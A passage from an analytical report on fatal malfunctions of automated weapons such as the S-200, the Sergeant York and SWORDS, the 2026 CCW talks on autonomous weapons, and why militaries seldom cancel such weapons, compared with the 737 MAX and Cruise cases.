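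Most members remain in both treaties. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) covers several disarmament meetings, including one that members of the cluster munitions convention held in Laos in the autumn of 2026. But the countries that left were among the members most likely to have to fight a large land war. They had given up the weapon only temporarily, although everyone had thought the decision was permanent.

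### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. Since 2023, a group of government experts had been working under a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This allowed them to draft parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

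The CCW's review conference in Geneva that November was supposed to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more carefully as "supporting or open to" such negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war were enough. Any one of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision.

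Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the draft text changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By his account, the supporters gave up a "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

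The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft this instrument, and governments will decide its legal status afterwards. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A senior UN official said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The earlier mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument, so a mandate to draft a whole one is some progress, but Russia and the United States can each still block a binding result.

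Past accidents seem to have played little part in the public argument. JURIST, ABC News and Løvold do not mention any Patriot, Aegis or Lohatla case in their accounts of the conference. The usual examples are hypothetical. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* describes an algorithm that mistakes a civilian for a fighter, and says it is hard to decide whether the commander, the soldier or the software company is responsible. Supporters of the weapons reply that machines react faster and could reduce human error. Delegates may have cited real accidents behind closed doors, where much of the bargaining took place.

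The accidents could support arguments on both sides. Patriot's software labelled a Tornado as a missile, which supports the fear of misidentification. The crew of the Vincennes got an aircraft's altitude wrong even though the ship's computer had it right, which supports the claim about human error. Most of the weapons involved are also not the ones that campaigners most want to ban. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots is pressing for prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people, whereas Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx are meant to hit missiles and aircraft. A treaty could ban weapons that target people and leave the older air-defence weapons in service, perhaps with new limits on their use.

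Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as others did for land mines and cluster munitions. They could then write a stronger text without Russian or American consent, but Russia, the United States and Israel, which all opposed the binding approach, could stay out. Such a treaty would be easier to agree on than the one that failed in Geneva, and most of its early members would probably be countries with no plans to buy the weapons.

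## Programmes that were cancelled or suspended

Political pressure, as well as malfunctions, helped end Britain's use of the M85 and the production of the CBU-105. Three other programmes look like better evidence that a malfunction can end a purchase. Ukraine stopped test-firing its missiles after one destroyed an airliner in 2001, and later retired that type. The Pentagon cancelled an automatic anti-aircraft gun in 1985. The U.S. Army sent an armed robot to Iraq in 2007, hardly used it and never bought more.

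### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, was crossing the Black Sea while Ukraine held an air-defence exercise with Russia on the coast of Crimea. A missile exploded about 15 metres above the airliner, which caught fire and fell into the sea. All 78 people on board died.

Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001* quotes the official investigators in Moscow, who found that the missile that brought down the airliner came from an S-200 battery near the town of Feodosia. Ukraine's defence ministry had at first said that its missile destroyed itself as planned, and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had said the weapons in the exercise could not have reached the air route.

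The S-200 is a Soviet system with a range of up to 300 kilometres, according to CSIS's *S-200 (SA-5 Gammon)*. Its missile has a radar receiver but no transmitter. A radar on the ground points a beam at the target, and the missile steers towards the reflection. The beam continues past the target, so a large aircraft far behind it can also reflect the beam. If the missile loses the first reflection while the radar is still transmitting, it may follow the second instead. The receiver cannot distinguish a target drone's reflection from an airliner's.

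Aviation Safety Network writes that the missile missed the drone, but American officials privately concluded that a different missile, an S-300, had already destroyed the drone, and that the S-200 then locked on to the airliner about 250 kilometres further away instead of self-destructing. In both accounts, the crew aimed at the drone and the missile locked on to the airliner without their direction. The planners could probably have prevented the accident by keeping airliners out of the whole area that a stray missile could reach, not just the area around the drone.

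Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksandr Kuzmuk, lost his job. The government paid the victims' families $200,000 for each person killed, but its agreement with Israel stated that Ukraine was not legally responsible. When some relatives sued, the defence ministry argued that a Ukrainian missile could not have hit the aircraft, partly because the S-200's IFF would have prevented it. The IFF argument is weak because a crew normally uses IFF to check the aircraft it is aiming at, and this crew was aiming at a drone. A court in Kyiv nevertheless ruled for the ministry in 2007. Announcing a repair to the missile would have been difficult for the ministry while it denied that the missile was to blame.

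Ukraine reportedly also banned test firings of its Buk, S-300 and similar missiles for seven years, which would mean until about 2008. This was a suspension, like the South African Army's withdrawal of its guns after Lohatla, but an unusually long one. The ban did not cover use in war, and units kept their missiles. It may have made the next accident more likely, because crews had fewer chances to practise.

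Ukraine had inherited its S-200s from the Soviet Union, so after the accident the government had no purchase to cancel and could only decide how long to keep them. It kept them for another 12 years. In 2012 S-200 units still protected industrial sites around Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv and other places, according to Militarnyi's *Analyzing S-200's Range*. The defence ministry retired the system in 2013, officially because it was becoming obsolete and cost too much to maintain, according to the Kyiv Post. Ihor Romanenko, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, told the newspaper that he and other officers had tried to keep it in service.

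Ukraine brought the S-200, the type of missile that had killed 78 people, back into use during the war with Russia. On 23 February 2024 it used the system against an A-50, a Russian radar aircraft, according to Online.UA's *Ukraine shot down Russian A-50 planes with Patriot and Soviet S-200 systems*. The military historian Andrii Kharuk told The Kyiv Independent that the missiles might have come from abroad, for example from Poland or Bulgaria, because Ukraine had scrapped its own. If he is right, Ukraine acquired more S-200 missiles after those deaths.

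### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York, also called DIVAD, was an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect American ground forces from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. A radar found the target and a computer helped aim the twin 40mm barrels. The Army planned to buy 614 systems for $4.04 billion, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986).

The Army wanted the gun ready in six and a half years instead of the 12 that its other large programmes averaged, so it started production before development had finished and put off much of the testing. Using an existing radar, gun and chassis was supposed to make this safe, but the parts proved hard to combine. GAO urged caution in earlier reports, and the Pentagon replied that the risks were not great enough to justify a delay. The contract with Ford Aerospace added to the pressure because it offered three yearly batches at fixed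 prices, and Army officials did not want to lose a good price by waiting. They ordered 146 guns before anyone had tested one under realistic battlefield conditions.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger stopped further production orders for the DIVAD gun in September 1984 until he had better test results. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) described the gun as a symbol of "rigged tests" and undisciplined spending, and predicted that the programme would end quietly.

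From December 1984 to May 1985, testers measured the gun against 163 contract specifications. It met 141 (87 per cent). The Army's evaluators thought seven of the 22 failures were particularly significant, including some that affected how well the gun detected targets and resisted enemy countermeasures.

The realistic tests, which ran from April to June, went much worse. Pilots playing the enemy hovered up to six kilometres away, beyond the gun's range, and destroyed the forces it was supposed to protect. According to Stars and Stripes (1985), the Army objected that Soviet pilots could not hit much from that distance, especially over Europe's cloudy, rolling country, but Pentagon officials overruled it.

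The Army concluded from these results that the Sergeant York was significantly better than the weapon it was due to replace. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, compared it with all the air-defence weapons available and found only a marginal improvement. The office also judged the gun unsuitable for combat because it was out of order too often. Its director, Jack Krings, said the gun "was not operationally effective", Time reported.

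Weinberger accepted DOT&E's assessment and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. "The system didn't work well enough," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985). He gave the gun's failure against distant helicopters as one of his main reasons. That was harder to correct than Patriot's rules for classifying aircraft, because new software could not increase the gun's range.

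Ford Aerospace had delivered 64 guns by GAO's count, or 65 according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper called it extremely rare to cancel a weapon already in production, and the decision surprised many Army leaders. Congress had created DOT&E two years before the cancellation. Without that office, Weinberger would have had the Army's more favourable report and less reason to overrule his officers.

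Money probably mattered too. Weinberger expected to save about $3 billion at a time when Congress and the public were resisting larger military budgets, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Scrapping the York gun* pointed out. But the government could have completed a large number of the guns for nearly the same amount as cancelling cost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Five days before the announcement, senior Army officials had warned Weinberger that stopping abruptly would be uneconomic.

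The best-known stories about the Sergeant York concern its aim. In one, usually dated to February 1982, the gun swung round during a demonstration and pointed at a reviewing stand of officers and other guests. In the other, its radar locked on to a latrine's exhaust fan. The Christian Science Monitor joked in 1985 that the gun had threatened latrines more than aircraft, so the fan story was already well known when Weinberger made his decision. Both stories seem to rest on press accounts rather than a published test report. The fan story is plausible, since a radar designed to detect helicopter blades might also detect a spinning fan.

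Weinberger did not give either story as a reason. If the gun did point at the guests in February 1982, that did not stop the Army from approving production three months later.

The Army still needed protection from helicopters. In January 1986 it proposed a new group of air-defence weapons, which by 1989 it expected to cost about $11 billion. Over three decades the Army developed four successive weapons for this job, including the Sergeant York, and all four were cancelled, at a total cost of more than $6.7 billion, according to FAS's *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD*. This record suggests that cancellation was more common for this kind of weapon than for most, and that it could happen without an accident.

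### SWORDS

SWORDS was a small tracked robot that carried a light machine gun. A soldier drove it and fired the gun by remote control, so it was not automated in the sense that Patriot and Phalanx are. It is relevant because of a popular story that the robots turned their guns on American soldiers in Iraq and the Army hastily withdrew them.

The US Army planned to send 18 armed SWORDS robots to Iraq in the spring of 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*. It eventually sent three, in June 2007. In April 2008, Kevin Fahey, the official responsible for the Army's ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that the gun had moved when nobody meant it to. Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) sensationalised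 the incident as a robot rebellion.

Fahey and the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, both corrected the story in Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008). Fahey wrote that SWORDS was "still deployed". Cynthia Black, a spokesperson for Foster-Miller, called the reports an "urban legend", but then confirmed that the robots had moved without a command three times. She said all three incidents happened before the robot passed a safety certification in 2006:

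- A wire came loose.
- A soldered connection broke.
- During a test on a 45-degree slope, the motor overheated and shut off, and the robot slid downhill.

Foster-Miller responded to the first two by adding spare wiring to every circuit and soldering every connection twice.

The robots had therefore moved by themselves, but there is no good evidence that they did so in Iraq, and Fahey said none had ever fired without an order. The timing of the incidents is less certain. Almost a decade later, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, the journalist Stew Magnuson described a demonstration for senior officers, shortly before the robots left for Iraq, at which one moved without a command. That is hard to reconcile with Black's claim that every incident came before the 2006 certification.

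The Army did not withdraw the robots, but it used them to guard bases from fixed positions behind sandbags instead of for what they were built to do. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller executive, said senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about sending them on combat missions for safety reasons. He asked why, in that case, the Army did not just put the gun on a tripod, as Magnuson reports in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. Fahey said that after the unintended movement "everybody lost confidence in it".

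The Army also had difficulty working out how to use the robots. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Holland Michel and Gettinger, 2016) quotes an Army colonel involved in the programme as saying that "nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot". Quinn thought the Army could not work out tactics until it had enough robots to train with, and it was unlikely to buy more until it had tactics.

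The Army had authorised 80 more robots but never had them built. In August 2007 an Army spokesman blamed limited funding, according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007), a post on Military.com. This was eight months before newspapers and magazines reported the story, so bad publicity did not cause the delay. The faults themselves could have caused it, since at least some were more than a year old by then.

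Lack of money is not a convincing explanation by itself. Holland Michel and Gettinger give the price of one SWORDS as $240,000, so 80 would have cost

80 × $240,000 = $19.2 million.

That is about 1 per cent of what the Army had spent on the Sergeant York. The Army could have found the money during a war if it had badly wanted armed robots, but Magnuson reported in 2008 that the responsible office had not asked for it. Shay (2010), in *Pandora's Box*, quotes an official statement that gives both reasons, saying that "some technical issues still remain" and that SWORDS "is not currently funded". Distrust of the robot probably made the Army less willing to pay for it.

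Foster-Miller's parent company, QinetiQ, developed a larger successor called MAARS, which American forces had not deployed by 2016. Ukrainian forces have since used armed ground robots. In the summer of 2025, one with a heavy machine gun defended a road junction against Russian attacks for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026).

### Deaths and the stage of a programme

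| | S-200 in Ukraine | Sergeant York | SWORDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | In service since Soviet times | Early production | Small trial in a war zone |
| Number fielded | Several units, still in use in 2012 | 64 delivered out of 614 planned | 3, with 80 more authorised |
| Substitute | Other missiles, such as the S-300 | Older guns and missiles | Soldiers, or a gun on a tripod |
| People killed by mistake | 78 | None | None |
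| What happened | Test firings suspended; retired 12 years later; revived in wartime | Cancelled | Never expanded |
| Reason given | Age and upkeep, for the retirement | Poor results in realistic tests | Technical problems and lack of funds |

None of these programmes was clearly cancelled because of a lethal malfunction. Only the Sergeant York was formally cancelled, and Weinberger cancelled it because it would not hit enough enemy targets. SWORDS comes closest to a weapon that a government gave up because it was unsafe, but the Army never announced such a decision, and the robot had not hurt anyone. The S-200 killed more people by mistake than any other weapon in the table, and Ukraine kept it the longest.

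The S-200 lasted and the other two weapons did not. The stage of each programme fits this outcome better than the availability of a substitute, since all three weapons had one. Ukraine's S-200 batteries were already guarding cities and factories. No unit yet depended on the Sergeant York, which the Army did not expect to be ready before March 1987, and the Army could do without three robots.

A weapon that is still in development has few chances to kill anyone by mistake, so the weapons that are easiest to cancel are also the least likely to have caused a fatal accident. For this reason, one cannot conclude from these three programmes that deaths make no difference. Separating the effect of deaths from the effect of timing would require a fatal accident involving an automated weapon that the armed forces had barely begun to use, and none of the three programmes had one.

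Fahey thought that one serious accident with an armed robot might keep the Army from fielding another for 10 to 20 years. SWORDS never had such an accident, but almost a decade after it went to Iraq, American forces still had no armed ground robots.

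## Why purchases usually continue

The table compares the weapons and accidents described so far. It leaves out the Forrestal fire, which an unguided rocket started, and the loss of the F-15Es over Kuwait, for which the best evidence suggests a fighter pilot was responsible.

| Case | People killed | Failure | Where blame fell | Outcome | Later purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting mines off China, from 1904 | Hundreds, by China's count | Mechanical | The mines' design | Redesign, by treaty | Navies kept contact mines |
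| USS Tang's torpedo, 1944 | 78 | Mechanical | The torpedo | Continuation; a safeguard in a later type | About 9,000 Mark 18s in all |
| Sergeant York, 1985 | None | Poor test results | The gun | Cancellation | Successor programmes |
| Aegis, USS Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | Misleading display (disputed) | The crew, and Iran | Change of use; promised redesign unconfirmed | At least 34 destroyers by fiscal 2005 |
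| Phalanx, USS El Paso, 1989 | 1 | Wrong classification, by the usual account | Unclear | Continuation | A later version, for several navies |
| Patriot, Dhahran, 1991 | 28 | Failure to fire | The software | Redesign | Upgrades and new interceptors |
| Phalanx, Yugiri, 1996 | None | Crew error, officially | Two officers | Brief suspension | The later version, with cameras |
| S-200, Flight 1812, 2001 | 78 | Missile followed the wrong aircraft | Disputed; a minister lost his job | Suspension of test firing | None known before retirement in 2013 |
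| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | 3 | Wrong classification | A transponder and crew procedures | Redesign and change of use | Upgrades, missiles and more battalions |
| M85 submunition, 2006 | Unknown | Duds | The fuze | Cancellation by Britain | None by Britain |
| Oerlikon guns, Lohatla, 2007 | 9 | Mechanical | A pin and the manufacturer | Suspension, then a refit | Spares and the refit |
| SWORDS, 2007 | None | Mechanical | Wiring and a motor | Change of use; expansion dropped | None |
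| CBU-105, 2015 | Unknown | Duds | The weapon and its Saudi users | Export suspension, then end of production | None |
| Tor, Flight 752, 2020 | 176 | Misaligned radar | The crew | No announced change | None known |
| Aegis, USS Gettysburg, 2024 | None | Faulty IFF and crew error | The captain and the IFF | Redesign and change of use | Over $55 million of repairs |
| Patriot, Bahrain, 2026 | None | Disputed | Nobody | No announced change | Orders continue |

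Eight of these cases were fatal, not counting the mines and cluster munitions, whose victims died over months or years. Those eight killed 663 people, and no government cancelled the weapon in response. The Sergeant York program ended after poor tests, and the two cluster munition programs ended partly because of political pressure.

People usually give one of five explanations for this pattern. More than one can be true of the same weapon.

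### Blame on the crew

The anthropologist Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the machine's reputation. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. In 2009 ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilots a set amount of time to take over. The rules don't cover how well the software and pilots work together, so if an accident results from their interaction, only the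 pilots can officially have failed. Fogarty's finding that Aegis "functioned as designed" had the same effect.

Purchases also continued when investigators blamed the weapon, so blaming the crew doesn't seem to be what protects a weapon, even though that explanation fits the Vincennes, the Yugiri and the Tor. South Africa's board of inquiry blamed a pin and the manufacturer, and the army bought spares and a refit. American investigators blamed Patriot's software for the failure at Dhahran, and the Army later bought an improved Patriot.

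Elish also describes an accident in which the machine was blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not have known that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about it, nearly two years later, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Similarly, nothing on the Patriot crew's screens at Dhahran showed that the clock had drifted. Elish's idea therefore helps to predict who will be blamed. It also helps to explain why the Navy took so long over the Aegis display, but not why it kept ordering Aegis ships.

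### No substitute while the threat lasts

A government under attack can't easily give up its air defences. This explains why the United States has kept Patriot and Aegis, and why the countries that border Russia have returned to land mines. It also fits the cases where governments did abandon a weapon, since Britain could fight without the M85 and the U.S. Army could guard a base without SWORDS.

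A government may keep an old weapon even when it has a substitute. South Africa was not expecting an air attack in 2007 and had new anti-aircraft missiles on order, yet it kept the guns. Ukraine also had other missiles when it kept the S-200.

Buyers can also be responsible for the lack of a substitute. MEADS was meant to replace Patriot, but the Pentagon dropped it partly to pay for Patriot upgrades. Each upgrade since then has made switching to another system more expensive.

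Countries choosing a system for the first time are freer to compare, but Denmark and Switzerland reportedly considered systems other than Patriot because its delivery was slow. They may also have had safety doubts that they preferred not to voice in front of an ally.

### Repairs cost less than replacement

Most of the faults in the table were cheap to correct compared with the price of a new weapon. Restarting the computer would have prevented the failure at Dhahran. The Navy's repairs to Aegis after the Gettysburg accident cost a small fraction of the price of a ship. The Sergeant York, which was cancelled, had a range that nobody could cheaply extend.

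The apparent cost of a repair depends on what the buyer thinks is broken. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces several military accidents to what Hawley called an "irreversible waterfall", in which users try the software only after basic changes have become too expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90 per cent of decisions affecting safety came at the concept stage.

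Aegis is a good example. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe was an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, and had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier equipment of this kind. Jaffe told Ding that he had wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and had ended up "literally screaming" at his boss about it. He said the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

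This account is one man's memory of an argument, and later events made him look right. But GAO had also found fault with Aegis testing before the Vincennes accident, in a study based on interviews from September 1987 to March 1988. Crews in the sea trials could guess the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks.

An altitude indicator would have been a small addition in 1975. Adding one after 1988 meant modifying ships already at sea, and the Navy studied the matter for years. Buyers in this position tend to choose repairs that leave the basic design unchanged.

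Software need not be so hard to change. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, an Air Force planning program began to fail under the volume of flights. Kessel Run, the Air Force unit that developed it, worked with its users and fixed it within 12 hours, whereas the corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran after its release. Ding admits that the Kabul evacuation was a single mission, in which an error might have sent an aircraft to the wrong airport but would not have shot one down. If weapons became as easy to correct, governments would have even less reason to cancel them after an accident.

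### The buyer investigates itself

According to Ding, officers on military boards of inquiry usually want to avoid implicating the senior officials who buy weapons. Fogarty's report on the Vincennes mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. That comparison slightly understates Fogarty's attention to the equipment, since he requested changes to the displays, but he did not ask who had chosen them or why.

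Inside and outside investigators reached different conclusions about two accidents. U.S. Central Command blamed the loss of the RAF Tornado in 2003 on the aircraft's transponder, while the British inquiry also criticised Patriot's rules for recognising missiles. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, found that the touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely.

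In both cases the outsiders found more faults in the equipment but had no power over its purchase. Britain could only send its findings to Washington. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, then announced that Northrop Grumman, which had built the steering system, would simplify the screens and add physical throttles.

Insiders do not always protect the design. The Army's study of Patriot crews began with a general's worry about their "lack of vigilance", as Hawley recalled in the Armed Forces Journal, but it also criticised the design. The Sergeant York's critics also worked inside the Pentagon, and Weinberger had the authority to act on their report. A candid report seems to have little effect on a purchase unless it reaches someone who can cut the funding.

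Secrecy causes a different harm by keeping other users from learning, as with the unreported pin failure before Lohatla. The political scientist Sagan searched formerly classified archives for the book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a history of close calls with American nuclear weapons. In a conference summary of this research, *Limits of safety*, Sagan writes that the "parochial interests" of an organisation's members limit what the organisation learns from accidents and near-accidents.

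### The case for buying more

All four of these explanations treat continued buying as a failure to respond. It may have been the right decision.

The deaths an automated weapon prevents are hard to count, but two attacks on American ships give some idea of them. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died. In January 2024 a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship. The two Phalanx accidents in the table killed one man in total. A navy that had removed its Phalanxes after the fatal accident would probably have lost more sailors than it saved.

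A rough calculation is possible for Patriot in 2003. It stopped nine Iraqi missiles, or at least eight, and killed three allied airmen. In 1991 Iraq had fired roughly 90 Scuds, and the one that hit the barracks at Dhahran killed 28 people. If nine missiles in 2003 had killed at the same average rate, the expected number of deaths would have been

9 × 28 ÷ 90 = 2.8.

That figure, 2.8, is almost exactly the number of airmen Patriot killed. Iraq's missiles were smaller in 2003 than in 1991, which would lower the estimate. But the nine missiles were heading for places the Army had chosen to defend, whereas many of the 1991 missiles landed in empty desert or the sea, so the true figure was probably higher. Commanders also had to decide before they knew how many missiles Iraq would fire or whether any would carry chemical weapons.

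The case for Patriot has since become much stronger. It has been Ukraine's main defence against Russian ballistic missiles since 2023. Two such missiles killed at least 34 people in Sumy in April 2025. Stopping one such attack would save more people than Patriot is known to have killed by mistake.

Aegis is harder to defend in this way, because the Vincennes killed 290 people when it shot down Flight 655. A supporter could answer that a carrier with a crew of about 5,000 depends on Aegis for protection. But those sailors serve in the navy that buys Aegis, while the passengers on Flight 655 had no say in the purchase. A government that counts only its own people's lives will judge almost any air-defence weapon worth buying.

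Another objection is that a military can repair a weapon instead of scrapping it, and that any weapon valuable enough to keep is worth repairing promptly. In 2003, the Army could have kept Patriot and also given its batteries the missing IFF codes.

The past balance may not hold for weapons with less supervision. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) argues that soldiers kept the mistakes of 2003 from multiplying because they could see something was wrong and stop firing. Thousands of copies of one program might make the same mistake in the same way, which is very unlikely with thousands of soldiers, and each copy could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition.

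Patriot and Phalanx were probably worth keeping, but it is less certain that governments kept them for that reason. Governments write about new threats and ageing parts in their budget documents, and none is known to have published a comparison of the lives a weapon had saved with the lives it had taken.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Researchers who study dangerous technology disagree about what an organisation should do after an accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that, even with careful staff, a system will sooner or later have a serious accident if it is both complex (its parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw) and tightly coupled (a failure spreads before anyone can step in).

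At Three Mile Island, a minor fault in the cooling system set off several automatic safety devices within 13 seconds. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. The safety equipment had made the plant harder to understand, and the operators, according to CNAS, took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve.

CNAS sees the Patriot shootdowns as what Charles Perrow called normal accidents. A Patriot battery shot down the Tornado because three protections failed together: the computer's classification, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the crew's judgement. Perrow saw only three choices for systems that could cause a catastrophe: live with the risk, shut the system down or redesign it radically. Armies have mostly lived with the risk and made small repairs.

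A more optimistic school studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which have few accidents despite obvious dangers. It concluded that a "high-reliability organisation" can run hazardous technology safely. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the usual conditions for this, including continual training, a strong safety culture, authority for the people closest to the problem, and learning from accidents and near misses. On this view, a government can keep the weapon if it improves the unit that uses it.

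*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares two highly automated air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. It concludes that training and doctrine can lead two services to use similar technology very differently. It adds that accidents remain possible, especially when people are under stress. Aegis ships, for example, shot down both Flight 655 and the Super Hornet.

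Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools. Perrow's theory puts airliners and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. The optimists' examples are also weak. Air traffic control is safe because its designers kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. The researchers also studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a pilot in difficulty could usually wait or land elsewhere.

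Leveson and colleagues conclude that risk depends on the particular design, and that removing a hazard usually works better than adding another safeguard. The weapons cases support this. End-stops would have removed the hazard at Lohatla. Patriot's standby rule was an added safeguard, and it contributed to a death.

Sagan compared the two schools using the history of American nuclear weapons and agreed more with Perrow. He attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence, in a passage from the book quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take the same near misses as proof of luck or as proof that the defences worked.

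Governments have acted as though the optimists were right, keeping the weapon and promising better crews. They have been less willing to pay for those crews, as Patriot's training shows.

### Accidents that change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies why some disasters change policy and others don't. He defines a potential "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals a danger to it, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, adds that a single event seldom makes change possible. More often, experience of the same problem has to build up. Even then, a new law may only send more money to existing programmes.

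Land mine injuries built up until governments agreed on a ban, whereas each shootdown looked like a separate misfortune. A near miss that stays secret can't be a focusing event, because it draws no public attention.

Some single disasters do change the rules. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But governments can also learn the wrong lesson. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that emergency services responded reasonably well to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but that Congress moved the federal disaster agency into a new department concerned mainly with terrorism, which left the country less ready for natural disasters such as Hurricane Katrina.

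### The 737 MAX and Cruise

Unlike automated weapons, civil machines are subject to an outside regulator that can order their owners to stop using them. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. After the crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure, and airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. An FAA analysis estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

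On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and Europe did so the day after that. The FAA at first said the aircraft was safe, but grounded it on 13 March after satellite data showed that the two flight paths were similar.

The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing stopped production for part of that time, changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, and made it easier for pilots to overpower. The FAA also required simulator training. Ryanair ordered 75 more of the aircraft two weeks after the FAA let it fly again.

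So 346 deaths and a worldwide grounding did not end purchases of the 737 MAX. On the scale used for weapons, this was a suspension and a redesign, followed by more orders. Boeing had to finish the repair before passengers could board again, whereas the Army kept using Patriot during the years it spent repairing it.

Having a regulator does not fully explain this, because the FAA had the same powers after the first crash and let the aircraft keep flying. By March, a second crash had made the first hard to dismiss, as Birkland's work would predict, and foreign regulators had grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. No foreign government can ground an American missile battery in this way, although a host country could order its removal.

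Airlines that had ordered Boeing's 737 MAX could not easily switch to Airbus. Airbus sold a similar aircraft, but it had years of orders to fill, and an airline that switched would have had to retrain its pilots. Airlines did cancel hundreds of 737 MAX orders in 2020, but the pandemic had also reduced demand for flights.

The outcome was different for Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed regulators' claim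 that it had not at first shown them the video of the dragging.

General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis for commercial reasons in December 2024, 14 months after the regulator stopped the cars in California. It had spent more than $10 billion, and it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Its rival Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in several cities.

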